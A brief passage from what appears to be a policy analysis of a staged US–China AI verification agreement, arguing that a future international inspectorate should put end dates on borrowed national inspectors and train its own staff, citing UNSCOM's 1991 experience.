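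Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to develop in stages, with the United States and China testing verification methods before other states join. By the time an international inspectorate opened, most people with experience of AI inspections would be American or Chinese officials. The new body would have a strong reason to borrow them, as UNSCOM borrowed specialists in 1991, and might then find it hard to stop. It could avoid this by setting an end date for every loan at the start and recruiting its own long-serving staff while the borrowed inspectors were still there to train them.
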